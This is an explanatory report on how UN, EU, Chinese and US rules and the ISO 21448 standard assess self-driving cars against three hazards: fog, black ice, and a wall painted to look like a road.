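The rule works better in fog because the car's detection range is easier to estimate than its grip. The system must detect conditions that shorten its range and compensate for them, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. If fog cuts the range to 50 m, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay can safely drive at up to 72 km/h. An inspector could check that figure in a fog chamber, but the regulation doesn't specify how thick the fog should be.

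The system must also continuously check its own range. As an example, the regulation suggests confirming that the system has detected at least one object as far away as the declared range since the car started. This shows that the sensors work, but it is weak evidence of their range in fog that the car enters an hour later. An empty road in fog may offer nothing to detect, so the sensor data can look much like data from an empty road in clear air. It would be safer for the system to assume a short range unless it has recently detected something far away, such as a signpost on its map.

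When the system returns control to the driver, it may wait four seconds before making its first warning more urgent. At 130 km/h the car travels 144 m in that time, so the system has to slow the car by itself while it waits for the driver. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must stop the car. Systems approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes when stopping, so the car can reach a hard shoulder if there is one.

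Two of the regulation's provisions apply to pictures of roads, although it doesn't mention such pictures. Under the first, the car must stop for a painted wall because the wall blocks the lane. The second states that a single perception malfunction should not lead to a hazardous event when nothing has failed. A working camera system that mistakes a wall for open road is a clear example of such a malfunction.

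The regulation's provisions on detection range and collisions would both be hard to enforce against a manufacturer whose car hit a wall painted to look like a road. The technical service tests detection range with a road user, such as a car or a pedestrian, not with a wall. The regulation forbids the system from causing any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and requires it to avoid any other collision when it safely can. Mark Rober's 2025 video made it much harder to argue that nobody would foresee a painted wall, but a manufacturer could still dispute whether a system that hadn't recognised the wall could have avoided it.

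### The UN regulation of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved rules for cars that need no driver. The forum adopted identical rules in two votes because two international agreements with different members govern vehicle standards, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The votes produced UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles under a shared system, and Global Technical Regulation 26, which countries write into their own law. *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (Vorano, 2026) explains that Canada, for example, still has to develop domestic rules.

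Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the parties have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027.

The new global rules for driverless vehicles cover far more than motorway driving, and apply to lorries and buses as well as cars. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, says the manufacturer must describe the operational design domain, including weather, lighting and road conditions. The system must drive at least as safely as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

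That standard is reasonably clear for fog, since a competent driver slows down. It is less clear for a painted wall, which might fool some competent drivers too. It could be too low for black ice, which competent drivers often fail to notice.

The main change is in how a manufacturer shows that its system is safe. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They rely more on the company's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use, and a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

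Governments are already working on gaps in the text. In September 2026, Britain listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessment, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that a car should stop itself safely when there is too little time to hand control to a person. Such a rule would matter when a car suddenly enters a fog bank.

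Monitoring cars in use can miss hazards that the cars fail to detect. The European Commission tested early-warning measures on recorded crashes and near-crashes, and found that the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well, and the time left before a collision did almost as well. But a car can calculate these figures only for objects it has detected. If it misses a stopped lorry and a passing driver swerves out of the way, its records may show an uneventful journey.

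In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology. That seems right for all three hazards, because the rules rely on the manufacturer to supply most of the evidence.

### The European Union and China

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU rules for driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and for automated parking. The system must recognise the limits of its operational design domain, anticipate when it is about to leave that domain, and bring the vehicle to a safe stop when it reaches the limits. The listed conditions it must recognise include rain, snow, fog, light and lane markings, but not ice on the road. However, the manufacturer must describe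 the road conditions the system needs.

The omission matters because of another clause, on vehicles that cut in front of the automated one. If the automated vehicle is 60 km/h faster, it must avoid a collision whenever more than 1.64 seconds remain before impact. The figure comes from

t = v/(2β) + 0.25 s

where v is the difference in speed and β is the braking deceleration, set at 6 m/s². The regulation requires vehicles to meet these times "independently of environmental conditions". On smooth ice, where β is about 1 m/s², the formula gives 8.8 seconds. No car can meet the requirement there by braking alone.

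A manufacturer may depart from the EU's figures if it documents its reasons and shows that the vehicle is still safe. Excluding ice from the operational design domain is simpler. The car must then detect ice to stay off it, but the regulation provides no test for detecting ice.

The regulation also suggests an overall target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. To show that it meets this target with 95 per cent confidence from driving alone, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death. With 1,500 vehicles each driving 12 hours a day, that would take more than four and a half years.

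An overall average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose 1 per cent of driving takes place in fog, where the death rate is 50 times the target, and the rate elsewhere is half the target. The fleet as a whole would still just meet the target. The EU partly guards against this by requiring manufacturers to show, for each safety-relevant scenario, that the risk is no higher than with a human driver. This is probably the most useful provision for fog and ice, but only if the approval authority requires separate figures for them.

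In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle, but only for automated parking systems, which may drive at no more than 30 km/h. Driverless taxis remain subject to the limit, so Europe will gather evidence on them slowly.

China helped lead the work on the global regulation. In January 2026 its representative told the UN working group that China's national regulation builds on the same draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These could include fixed tests, which the UN text mostly leaves out, but the session report doesn't describe the provisions or mention ice or fog.

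### ISO 21448 and the painted wall

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that occur without a fault, such as a camera mistaking ice for water. Safety engineers traditionally look for faults, such as a broken wire or a crashed computer. The standard calls the weakness in the system a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. Fog, black ice and a misleading picture are all triggering conditions.

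The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The aim is to make the known hazardous situations acceptably safe and to search for unknown ones until few are likely to remain. The table applies the standard's main steps to a camera-only car and a painted wall.

| Step | Applied to the painted wall |
|---|---|
| Define the function | The car drives at up to 64 km/h and must stop for a blocked lane |
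| Identify the hazard | The car fails to brake for a solid object |
| Find the insufficiency and its trigger | The software trusts perspective and size; a well-aligned picture supplies both |
| Change the design | Add lidar, check how the image grows, or limit the speed |
| Test the known case | Repeat runs with different pictures, light and camera heights, plus harmless billboards |
| Search for unknown cases | Look for other surfaces that give false depth, such as mirrors, screens and printed lorries |
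| Decide and monitor | Judge the remaining risk, release the system and investigate new incidents |

The standard does not require a manufacturer to eliminate every hazard it finds. Suppose a car would encounter a painted wall once in ten billion hours, and every encounter would kill someone. That death rate would be a thousandth of the EU's suggested target, so the manufacturer could reasonably decide to do nothing about painted walls.

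Suppose the car meets dangerous black ice once in 1,000 hours, fails to detect it 1 per cent of the time, and one in 1,000 of those failures is fatal. Black ice would then use up a tenth of the target. These figures are illustrative, but they show why black ice deserves far more effort than painted walls.

The result also depends on how broadly the manufacturer defines the trigger. A wall painted to look like a road is extremely rare, but other large, flat surfaces that give a false impression of distance are not. A different trigger had a similar result in the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, when a white trailer blended into a bright sky and the car didn't detect it across its path. A manufacturer will learn little from the painted wall if it classifies the trigger as a film prop, but it may fix several problems at once if it investigates why its software didn't use the evidence of depth.

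Unknown triggers are the hardest part. If a manufacturer drives a million kilometres without discovering a new one, the true rate could still be as high as three per million kilometres, at 95 per cent confidence. Summer driving is also poor evidence about ice.

ISO 21448 is voluntary, but its approach now appears in EU law. The EU's definition of operational safety covers hazards that arise without a system fault, such as missed detections and disturbances from fog or sunlight. Approval authorities must also check how a vehicle handles objects that are difficult to detect, so they could test it with a painted wall.

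### What the United States tests

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates suspected defects afterwards, as it did with Tesla and Zoox. The agency's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking comes closest to a perception test. As issued, it requires most manufacturers to fit a compliant system to every new car and light truck by September 2029.

In one test, the car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 80 km/h and must stop without touching it, even though the driver does not brake. Other tests, some of them in the dark, use moving vehicles and pedestrians. The rule also limits phantom braking, so the car must not brake hard when it drives over a steel plate on the road or between two parked cars. Rober's tests did not check for this.

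NHTSA runs these tests on dry, high-grip surfaces, without rain, fog or smoke, and avoids driving into a low sun. Passing therefore shows that the car recognises a stopped vehicle in good conditions. From 80 km/h, a car needs 47 m to stop on asphalt with a grip of 0.7, but 263 m on smooth ice. The rule has no test with a picture of a road.

NHTSA is preparing guidance on what driverless cars should be able to do. It opened a year-long public consultation on 31 July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The proposed chapters cover system capabilities and behavioural competencies, safety cases, and encounters with emergency crews. A competency is a task such as stopping for a blocked lane, and the guidance could specify the weather and distance for each one. Because the guidance will be voluntary, a manufacturer that falls short of it won't automatically break any rule.

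### Fixed tests or a safety argument

The results of fixed tests are easy to compare and hard to dispute. Anyone with a track and a dummy car can check whether a system stops, without access to the company's documents. But a manufacturer may design for the test, so a car that brakes perfectly for one dummy on dry asphalt could still miss a real lorry in fog.

A safety argument can cover situations that no regulator has listed, and it leaves engineers free to choose their sensors. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomes the UN rules as neutral between technologies. But the manufacturer selects much of the evidence, and outsiders may never read it. Under the EU's rules, the company keeps the detailed hazard analysis. The authority can inspect it on site, but assesses it through spot checks.

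Newer software makes such arguments harder to judge. Japan has warned the UN group about systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, because investigators may struggle to reproduce an error or find its cause. A fixed test is particularly valuable for such a system because it measures what the car does, even if no one can explain how the model works.

The present rules combine the two approaches unevenly.

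| Hazard | Measurable pass mark | What the manufacturer must argue |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle in clear air | Minimum detection range (UN Regulation 157); stop without contact (United States) | That results on a track hold on real roads |
| Stopped vehicle in fog | None for a given visibility, but the speed must suit the detection range | That the car notices its range has shrunk |
| Ice | None | That the car recognises ice early enough to slow down |
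| Picture of a road, or misleading paint | None | That such errors are rare or that another check catches them |

Fog would be the easiest gap to close. Researchers already test sensors in fog chambers, so a regulator could place a stationary car in one and measure how far away the system recognises it. The manufacturer would then have to show that its cars always drive slowly enough in such fog to stop within that distance.

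Regulators could also test for ice, but the test must include wet roads. A track could have a strip of clear ice and a strip of water that look alike, and the regulator would record how far before each strip the car starts to slow. A car that slowed for both would be safe but overcautious, so the score should count false alarms as well as missed ice.

An approval authority could test cars with a varied set of pictures and road markings that it keeps secret and changes every year. If it always used the same picture, manufacturers would soon train their software to recognise it.
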